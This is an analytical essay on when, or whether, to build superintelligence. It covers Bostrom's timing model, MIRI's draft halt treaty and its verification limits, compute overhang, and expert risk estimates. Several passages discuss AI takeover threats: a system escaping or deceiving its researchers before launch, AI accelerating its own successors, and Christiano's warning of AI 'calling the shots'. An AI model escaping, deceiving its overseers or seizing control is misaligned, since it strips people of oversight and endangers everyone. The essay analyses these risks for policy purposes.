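A launch can also be delayed, so Bostrom models the best date for it. His timing model uses four quantities. Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate *d*₀, which he sets at 1/40. After a successful launch, the yearly rate falls to *d*₁, which he sets at 1/1,400. The transition risk starts at *p*₀, and further safety work lowers it at a rate *s*. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *s* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

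A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time *t*, are

(1 − e^(−*d*₀*t*))/*d*₀ + e^(−*d*₀*t*) · (1 − *p*₀e^(−*st*))/*d*₁.

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if the launch comes as soon as the transition risk has fallen to

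(*d*₀ − *d*₁)/(*d*₀ + *s*).

Above this threshold, another year of safety work adds more to life expectancy than another year of ordinary deaths takes away. The threshold is 97% with no safety progress, as in the simple model. It falls to 69% when research removes 1% of the risk each year, 18.6% at 10%, and 3.4% at 50%.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
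| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

These waits are Bostrom's, except for the 31.4 years. His table gives 14.3, which doesn't fit his formula and which a reader identified as a typo. Very slow progress shortens the wait because people gain little by waiting, and very fast progress shortens it because they soon have what they were waiting for. The long waits occur when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real. If the starting risk is 99% and there is no progress, the best choice is never to launch. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept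 the model and still want a ban.

The model so far treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to one today. Bostrom also tries a 3% discount rate, which makes each year count 3% less than the one before. Discounting lengthens the wait, because the centuries after a launch lose most of their value while the danger of dying soon counts nearly as much as before. With a starting risk of 20% that falls 10% a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 are worth about 18, so the break-even risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 44%.

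If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, launching immediately is again the best choice in the same example. Bostrom then adds risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He assumes that each extra year is worth less than the one before, and takes the rate of decline from health economics. Doubling the length of a life then makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. With all three adjustments, the best wait is 1.1 years, and the launch then carries a 17.9% risk of killing everyone.

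### One risk under both views

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had earlier weighed background risk against transition risk for humanity as a whole. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. If a successful launch ends the background risk, the threshold is *d*/(*d* + *s*), almost the same formula as before, except that *d* is now humanity's yearly chance of extinction. This makes *d* far smaller on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view, where it is a yearly death rate of 2.5%.

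The following calculation, which is not in either paper, applies both formulas to a transition risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, with a background risk to humanity of 0.1% a year. The 0.1% is an assumption chosen only for illustration.

| Launch date | Transition risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives | Average years left to people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80.0% | 1,120 |
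| 8 months | 18.6% | 81.3% | 1,121 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 87.8% | 1,094 |
| 11 years | 6.3% | 92.7% | 1,006 |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 96.2% | 692 |

The best date is 8 months away for existing people and 29 years away for the species. (If the risk falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year, instead of by 10% over each year, the dates are three and a half months away, at a risk of 19.4%, and 30 years away, at a risk of 1.0%.) Under the model's assumptions, half the people alive today would be dead by the later date.

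On the impersonal view, the best wait depends heavily on the background risk of extinction. It is 8 years if that risk is 1% a year and 51 years if it is 0.01%, but it is always finite. A species that faces a constant risk of 0.1% a year has a 63% chance of dying out within a thousand years, so if a safe superintelligence would end that risk, the impersonal view favours building one eventually. A permanent ban makes sense on this view only if people can lower the background risk by other means, or if superintelligence can't be made safe enough.

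The values in the last column change surprisingly little near their maximum. Waiting five years instead of eight months lowers existing people's life expectancy by about 2% and the transition risk by more than a third. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Bostrom's post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong. Bostrom's short waits hold for people who give no weight to future generations, but even modest concern for them makes the best wait much longer. In this example, it goes from 8 months to 11 years if people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations.

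The short waits also depend on a simplification about when people die. A constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future. In a world of about eight billion, 170,000 deaths a day is roughly 0.8% of the population a year, a third of the model's 2.5%. Using 0.8% in the formula lowers the threshold in the example from 18.6% to about 6% and lengthens the wait to around 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years rather than months, even for somebody who cares only about the living.

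The best wait depends as much on the size of the benefit as on the death rate. If superintelligence brought only 20 extra years of life, the best wait in the original example would also rise from 8 months to about 11 years. A larger benefit would shorten the wait only slightly. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the best wait would still be 5 months, because people would still gain by making the launch more likely to succeed.

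Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". He also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. Bostrom's model provides a possible reason. Suppose a breakthrough cut the starting risk from 80% to 50%, with safety progress at 10% a year. Self-interested people would launch after 9.4 years instead of 13.8, at the same 18.6% risk.

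The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his model, as Bostrom describes it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it. That decision depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, faster growth is a poor reason to risk everyone's life. The planner will tolerate a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates. Jones's result supports the emphasis on medicine in the case for building, since extra income may lose its value to people sooner than extra years of life do.

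### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress before superintelligence exists, because researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can probe its failures, add oversight and use its abilities to help with the work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress slows once the easy problems run out.

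In one of his scenarios, researchers have the system but have not released it. They lower the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years and 25% for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the two periods of fastest progress and brings the risk down to about 10.5%. If the risk starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years.

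He then lets the decision-maker also choose how quickly to reach the system. If it would otherwise take 20 years and the starting risk is again 20%, the best plan is to have it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, because the earlier years of research are worth less than the time they take. This is the reasoning behind his motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving fast towards the capability, then being ready to slow down before deploying it at full scale.

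The advice depends on the assumption that the danger begins at launch. In the model, a finished system can sit in a laboratory for more than a year without causing the catastrophe researchers are trying to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, and that systems close to superintelligence could make the world more dangerous through new weapons or war. He treats the second possibility as a reason to keep the pause short. But if the system can escape or deceive the people studying it before launch, building it sooner brings forward part of the transition risk as well as the benefits.

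A developer would also need a large enough lead over its rivals to pause. Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months, much less than the 1.3 years his scenario requires, so a single developer could gain only part of the windfall before a rival caught up.

The impersonal view again gives a different answer. In the same scenario, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, Binder's rule would have the researchers continue through the windfall and wait about 33 years in all, until the risk was 4.7%. Neither author makes this calculation either. Because of diminishing returns, the wait is about as long as in the earlier example, but the risk at the end is five times as high.

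### Objections and replies

The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, agrees that an aligned superintelligence would offer excellent prospects for life extension. But he finds the argument's "single-minded focus on people alive today" very uncharacteristic of Nick Bostrom, whose *Astronomical Waste* argues at length that future people should matter more than almost anything else.

On LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his all-things-considered view. He thinks it might be one component of a more plausible view, and finds it useful to examine one component at a time. He had meant to include an impersonal analysis but left it out because the paper was already long.

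Oliver Habryka, one of the critics there, was not satisfied and argued that the moral assumption settles the matter in advance. If humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for the present generation, and only AI can provide it, then of course humanity should gamble on AI. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked everything on very slim chances of living forever. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

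Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the plainest terms, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is evidence against a strongly impersonal reading of public opinion, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to future generations. Habryka only needs people to give future generations a small weight, since that is enough to add years to the wait.

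Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but thought concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel. He left the wish that the world not end for an impersonal analysis, which he never wrote. But people alive today have that wish, so a person-affecting view based on their preferences as well as their lifespans would have to count it.

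#### The 97% figure

A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows the risk of death to be read as the share of humanity that dies. One commenter pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is even worse, because the second leaves survivors who could continue the human race.

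Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". He added that choosing people to kill may differ morally from letting a technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance. These replies are fair, but they also make the 97% figure much less useful in an argument for building, because a high average is little help in deciding whether anyone should take the gamble.

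The figure also depends on the assumption that death is the worst possible outcome. Other commenters pointed out that an AI obedient to a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure were as bad as a success is good, the break-even risk would be about 49%. Few people expect every failure to be that bad, but even a modest share of such failures would lower the figure.

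#### Other routes to longer life

The surgery comparison works best for a patient with only one treatment available, and Yudkowsky and Soares propose another. In Bostrom's account, they want a treaty with no end date but seem to favour eventually building superintelligence with help from people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence. LessWrong commenters argued that more intelligent humans could work on ageing as well as alignment. One complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to advance without superintelligence.

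By Bostrom's formula, if ordinary medicine halved the death rate, so that people could expect 80 more years instead of 40, the best wait in the 20% example would grow from 8 months to 6.6 years. He considers a more extreme case, in which people become confident that medicine will soon slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting fifty years for safety research would then lead to no more deaths than waiting ten years would now, and might be the best choice.

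Bostrom replied to his critics that progress on ageing has so far been slow. Several commenters suggested freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, but this faces formidable social obstacles even if it works. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, which he sees as a further reason to place any pause as late as possible. But this hope also weakens his case for haste, because the more medicine can gain from weaker and safer systems, the less existing people lose by waiting for superintelligence.

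#### Successors that aren't human

A more radical objection is that human extinction need not end everything valuable. If an AI replaced humanity and created minds with good lives, then on an impersonal view much of the future's value might be saved. *Astronomical Waste* gives this idea some support. In it, Bostrom defines existential risk by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life", not of human beings, and his larger estimates of the lives at stake include people simulated on computers.

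If a future run by such successors were half as good as a human one, the 20% transition risk would count as 10%, and the impersonal wait in the example would fall from 29 years to about 22. But an AI that wiped out its makers would presumably have goals they did not intend, which might not include anybody's happiness. One commenter expected such an AI to leave "a horrible scar with unrecognizable values". The objection makes no difference on the person-affecting view, since everyone now living would be dead either way.

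### What the extra time would be for

The case for all of these delays depends on the transition risk falling over time, which happens only if researchers work to reduce it. If they stopped along with everyone else, or spent the delay preparing more powerful systems, people would suffer the harms of waiting and gain little safety.

Amodei's change of mind about slowing down is consistent with this. In the formula's terms, he thinks safety progress during a pause in 2023 would have been close to zero because the models were so weak, and that it is much faster now. If work on current models could halve the risk each year, even self-interested people facing a 20% risk should wait 2.6 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to 3.4%.

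Amodei and Bostrom agree that extra time is worth more once researchers have capable systems to study, but they disagree about when to slow down. Bostrom's motto favours speed until the decisive system exists. Amodei wants to slow down before then, partly because AI is already helping to build its successors. If that process is fast, there may be little time between the first system worth studying and one that nobody can control. In that case, slowing down a little too early would be much safer than slowing down too late.

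The years before 2023 were of some use for safety, because researchers could develop theories and test methods on weaker systems. Bostrom allows for moderate progress of 5% or 10% a year in this period. Nobody has measured the true rate, before 2023 or since. The 70% a year in his windfall is also an assumption, and the advice to hurry depends on it.

Extra time can also help people find out how dangerous a system is, even if they can't yet make it safer. Bostrom models this with a series of tests. The starting risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, all treated as equally likely at first. Each time research lowers the risk by a fifth, the developer runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A very dangerous system will probably fail repeatedly, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

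With such tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. In one scenario this lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk, because the developer no longer holds back systems that look safe. In both scenarios the tests help only if a bad result can stop the launch, and a developer with a rival a few months behind may find that delay hard to accept.

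## Whether a halt could hold, and what a failed one would do

A developer can spend only as much time on safety as its rivals allow, unless the rivals stop too. The second premise of the argument for building is that nobody can bring about such a halt, and that trying to will make the world more dangerous.

### Technologies that people left alone

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published a blog post called "The future of AI is already written". In *Technocalvinism*, Drago interprets the post to mean that if you can't beat the people building AI, you might as well join them. He replies that technology's path isn't completely fixed, and that people can choose which kinds to develop first.

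To gather evidence on this question, the research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of restraint. They include countries and companies that held back by their own choice, by agreement with others, or because outsiders forced them to.

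These lists show that people don't always build what they can, but not how often restraint works, because nobody keeps a matching list of cases where it failed. Many of Maas's cases also need further study.

Geoengineering is a good example of restraint. It could cool the planet, for instance by reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet large countries and global organisations have not pursued it. But a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, and no company could sell the result. An AI developer, by contrast, can charge for its product this year, and its government may fear what a rival would do with the same technology.

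The record on nuclear weapons is less encouraging. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one model for a ban on superintelligence. That treaty has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not make it give up its programme.

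Whether this record counts as a success depends on how many failures the world can survive. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, and humanity has so far survived the exceptions. If a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, a halt on AI could not allow even one exception like North Korea. A trained AI model is also harder to control than the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, which inspectors can weigh and lock up, because the model is a file that anyone with access can copy. AI is easier to control in one respect, because the best chips come from a handful of factories that a country would struggle to copy in secret.

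### What a halt has to control

Developers need chips, data centres, algorithms and skilled people. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with the computing power of as few as 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

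Algorithms are harder to contain because they are ideas, and the people who have them can move abroad or work in private. A halt still has to account for them, because a fixed limit on computing permits increasingly dangerous models as algorithms improve and developers need fewer chips to reach the same level of ability.

A halt also has to begin before a dangerous model exists. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and inspectors cannot prove that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore considers creating a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, along with progress in algorithms. The spread of chips is only difficult to reverse, and a government that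 refuses inspections can still change its mind.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which published his case against bans in 2001. MIRI has now drafted a ban. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, has no end date, and they expect a halt might need to last for decades.

The United States and China would lead the treaty as the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Other countries would have a reason to join, since members could keep buying AI chips and outsiders generally could not.

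The treaty's main limit is on the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may also train existing models further, but with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

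These limits are severe enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, whose training used about three times the computation they allow. Scher and colleagues set them low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and better algorithms will get more out of the same computation.

To enforce the limits, inspectors must know where the chips are. Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. They could keep their chips and continue running existing models for customers. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Council could cap how many the world makes each year. The search for existing chips would start with the largest clusters, because they could be used to break the limits soonest.

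| Size of cluster, in H100s or equivalent | Time needed to reach the banned amount of training | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the targets roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to break the limit. The treaty's articles are stricter. They give governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, which looks unrealistic compared with the two years in the timetable.

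Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic inside the declared facilities to check that nobody is training a large model. If they couldn't be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, training across many small sites, and better AI chips, but not research on particular uses such as medicine.

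A government that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and if the Council agrees, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Governments would start with sanctions and visa bans against violators, but could go on to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and air strikes. A country may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must give up its large clusters or make them unusable. Other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

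Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Striking a country that already has nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous. The chance of a war that ends in catastrophe belongs in *b*, the risk if nobody builds.

### Where verification is weakest

Under the treaty's inspection rules, a challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own soil. The other country would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum, or on the threat of force.

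Nobody can yet account for all the existing chips either. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. They can't completely rule out a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be hard to hide.

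By the treaty's figures, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do a hundred times the banned amount of training in about four months. That is about 25 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, another leading Chinese model of 2025. It might not be enough to produce superintelligence, but inspectors would have only months to find the cluster.

Frontier training may also move out of large data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that developers can now spread a large training run across sites with about a hundredth of the network capacity otherwise needed. If this continues, within a decade inspectors could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically. A treaty could restrict further research on such methods, but people would still know the existing ones.

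Research is harder to police than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work, so governments could plausibly keep track of them. But a small group with a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 promising ways to check on research, including ways to find secret projects and monitor known organisations. These methods still need work, and many would intrude on researchers' privacy.

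The treaty's assumptions may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could automate AI research, and they thought that running the models of August 2025 would do little to bring superintelligence closer. A year later, Amodei called for a slowdown, partly because, he said, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. If he is right, inspectors would have to check what people do with existing models as well as whether anyone is training new ones. That is much harder, and it could mean monitoring very small clusters, because a model needs so few chips to run.

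### How long a halt could last

Even if inspectors found every large cluster, progress in algorithms would gradually make small ones dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, while Barnett cites estimates ranging from three to 60. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s today, 16 would be enough in about six years at a factor of three a year, or in just over a year and a half at a factor of 60.

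A single discovery can also use up years of this margin at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Limits on computing might slow this progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. But the model leaves out the possibility that AI rapidly improves its own software without more chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on computing would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably also need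 some restrictions on research.

Growing stocks of chips also limit how long a halt could hold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause together, with one six months behind the other. If the country behind cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up, which would give the leader time to find out and respond. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project runs faster the later it starts. One that started in month 24 would need only 5.7 months.

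As the warning time shrinks, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter each other from cheating. After 18.9 months, the warning time falls below 6.9 months, and monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold for 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not hold at all. A shared commitment to safety research would make cooperation more valuable and extend the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

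Gan's figures are illustrative, but all of them fall well short of the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, proposed in Plan A by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They fall even further short of the decades MIRI envisions. The treaty's power to cap chip production therefore matters a great deal, because the warning time in Gan's model would stop shrinking if the world's stock of computing power stopped growing. But people would also lose the benefits of using more chips for existing AI.

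### What the government and voters stopped in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though a June executive order disclaims one.

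These events are good evidence that a government can keep a leading model from its users, even with powers designed for something else. But withdrawing a finished model is very different from preventing the training of a new one. The order covered two models from one company and lasted 19 days, during which the models still existed and other developers could keep working.

Voters also proved willing to stop data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about them, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres nearly every time (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

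A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, or abroad, and the chips it already has keep running. It could also satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own electricity and using less water, but that would do nothing to prevent superintelligence. If local opposition leads companies to scatter their chips across many sites, governments might find them harder to track. A halt would need political will directed at training, sustained for years in several countries at once.

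### Overhang

If a halt fails, or ends before researchers know how to make AI safe, developers may resume with far better chips and algorithms than they had when they stopped. AI might then advance explosively, and people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists this overhang of chips and algorithms among the ways a pause could backfire.

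The size of the jump can be estimated from Gan's assumptions that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Gan does not make this calculation, which also assumes that chip stocks keep growing at the same rate throughout. Research would restart at twice its old speed after a one-year halt, and at 32 times its old speed after a five-year halt. Without a halt, it takes about three months to cover the second half of the distance from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. After a five-year halt, it would take about three days.

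*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) concludes that the overhang can make a pause safer. Its model separates the danger of having a powerful system in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each gain in ability. A lab that pauses early spends extra months with a relatively weak system. When it resumes, it has more computing power, so it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels.

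In the paper's example, an early pause lowers the total risk even if researchers learn nothing from it. The benefit disappears if the pause starts at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the risk because the lab waits with a more dangerous system.

People who worry about overhang would dispute the model's assumption that a given gain in ability is equally dangerous whether it takes a year or a day. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that a pause could still add to the risk if faster gains are more dangerous because nobody has time to notice problems and fix them.

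Halt advocates can reply that a well-designed treaty limits the overhang. MIRI's draft restricts research into algorithms and chips and allows a cap on chip production. Companies would presumably also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them. Governments might keep the restrictions until alignment researchers had years of success, and then hand further development to a single project under global monitoring. These safeguards depend on the treaty ending in an orderly way. If it collapses because a major country withdraws, the existing chips will remain and nobody will be in charge of how development restarts.

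### Work that moves elsewhere

A halt that leaves some developers out may let them take the lead. Bostrom warns that work could continue in secret or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries, much as Yudkowsky argued in 2001. A national ban that exempts the armed forces could have a similar effect. Research would continue with less public oversight, more emphasis on weapons and perhaps less competent work on alignment.

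Caution in one country can raise the risk for the world. In Gan's model, the trailing country learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If the leader caps its monthly risk, its chance of causing a catastrophe falls, but the overall chance of one rises. The cap slows the leader mostly in the late stages, which lets the less careful rival catch up when AI is most dangerous.

But moving frontier research is harder than moving a factory. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that innovation needs capital, an educated population and the rule of law, and that countries which flout international rules rarely attract innovation. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, so rules can more easily prevent an invention than its spread. This suggests that a halt before the decisive breakthrough would drive less research elsewhere than one afterwards. The argument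 applies less to China, which already has frontier developers.

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, and those that push less work elsewhere are not always safer in other ways. A leading developer that pauses to use its lead for safety work pushes little elsewhere, but its pause ends as soon as a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries a greater risk of bad rules and military exemptions. A worldwide ban with strict inspections keeps the work from moving elsewhere, but for the same reason it could become permanent, and the system that enforces it could eventually turn totalitarian.

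Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They consider superintelligence a greater danger to freedom, because on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control it. Their limit of 16 H100s would also leave almost all private individuals unaffected. But if algorithms improved so much that people could train dangerous models on home computers, inspectors would have to monitor those computers too, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

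### Safety work during a halt

A halt could also deprive safety researchers of the more capable systems that Amodei and Bostrom think they most need to study. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more.

Still, under MIRI's treaty researchers could keep testing today's models, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations. But researchers would lose the next generation of models, which might reveal new problems and help to solve them. Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on that help, because an early system may not be able to solve the alignment problem, and a system capable enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to build.

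They also reject waiting for the best moment to stop. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a pause planned for the last moment could easily come too late.

Several of the harms on Bostrom's list could occur even if no halt began. A campaign for a halt might polarise the public, push AI companies to play down the risks, or convince governments that AI is a prize worth racing for. If governments ignored the campaign and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to later warnings. But Bostrom also mentions possible gains from a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research as a compromise, and he doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects are. His list shows that a campaign could do harm, but the argument for building depends on the stronger claim that the expected harm outweighs the chance of success.

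Governments could avoid some of these harms by preparing for a halt without starting one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global "pause button" and recommends planning for it now. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by locating chips, developing tamper-resistant monitoring and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. The same measures would be useful even without a halt, because they would help governments slow AI down or enforce safety rules. Barnett thinks these preparations can't wait for proof of danger, because governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

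## Whether one's own project would be safer

A developer that thinks a halt unlikely still needs a reason to believe that its own system would be less dangerous than its rivals'. In the formulas, the risk from its own project, *m*, has to be well below the risk if others build without it, *r*. Hardly anyone has published an estimate of the gap. Almost all the well-known figures describe the danger to the world from AI in general, and they range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

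### What the risk estimates refer to

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which questioned 2,778 people in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. A similar question to the audience of a public event at Harvard produced a mean of 50.5%.

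These answers are now old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions another round in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in October 2025.

More recent surveys use different definitions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most tasks by 2030. That definition includes disasters far short of extinction, but it leaves out a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

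*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much lower threshold, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of risk had more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the number fell to five. So the experts think precautions help a lot, but they were not judging a world in which only one company takes them.

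Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warns of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people can't stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance at about 10% for the next year, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

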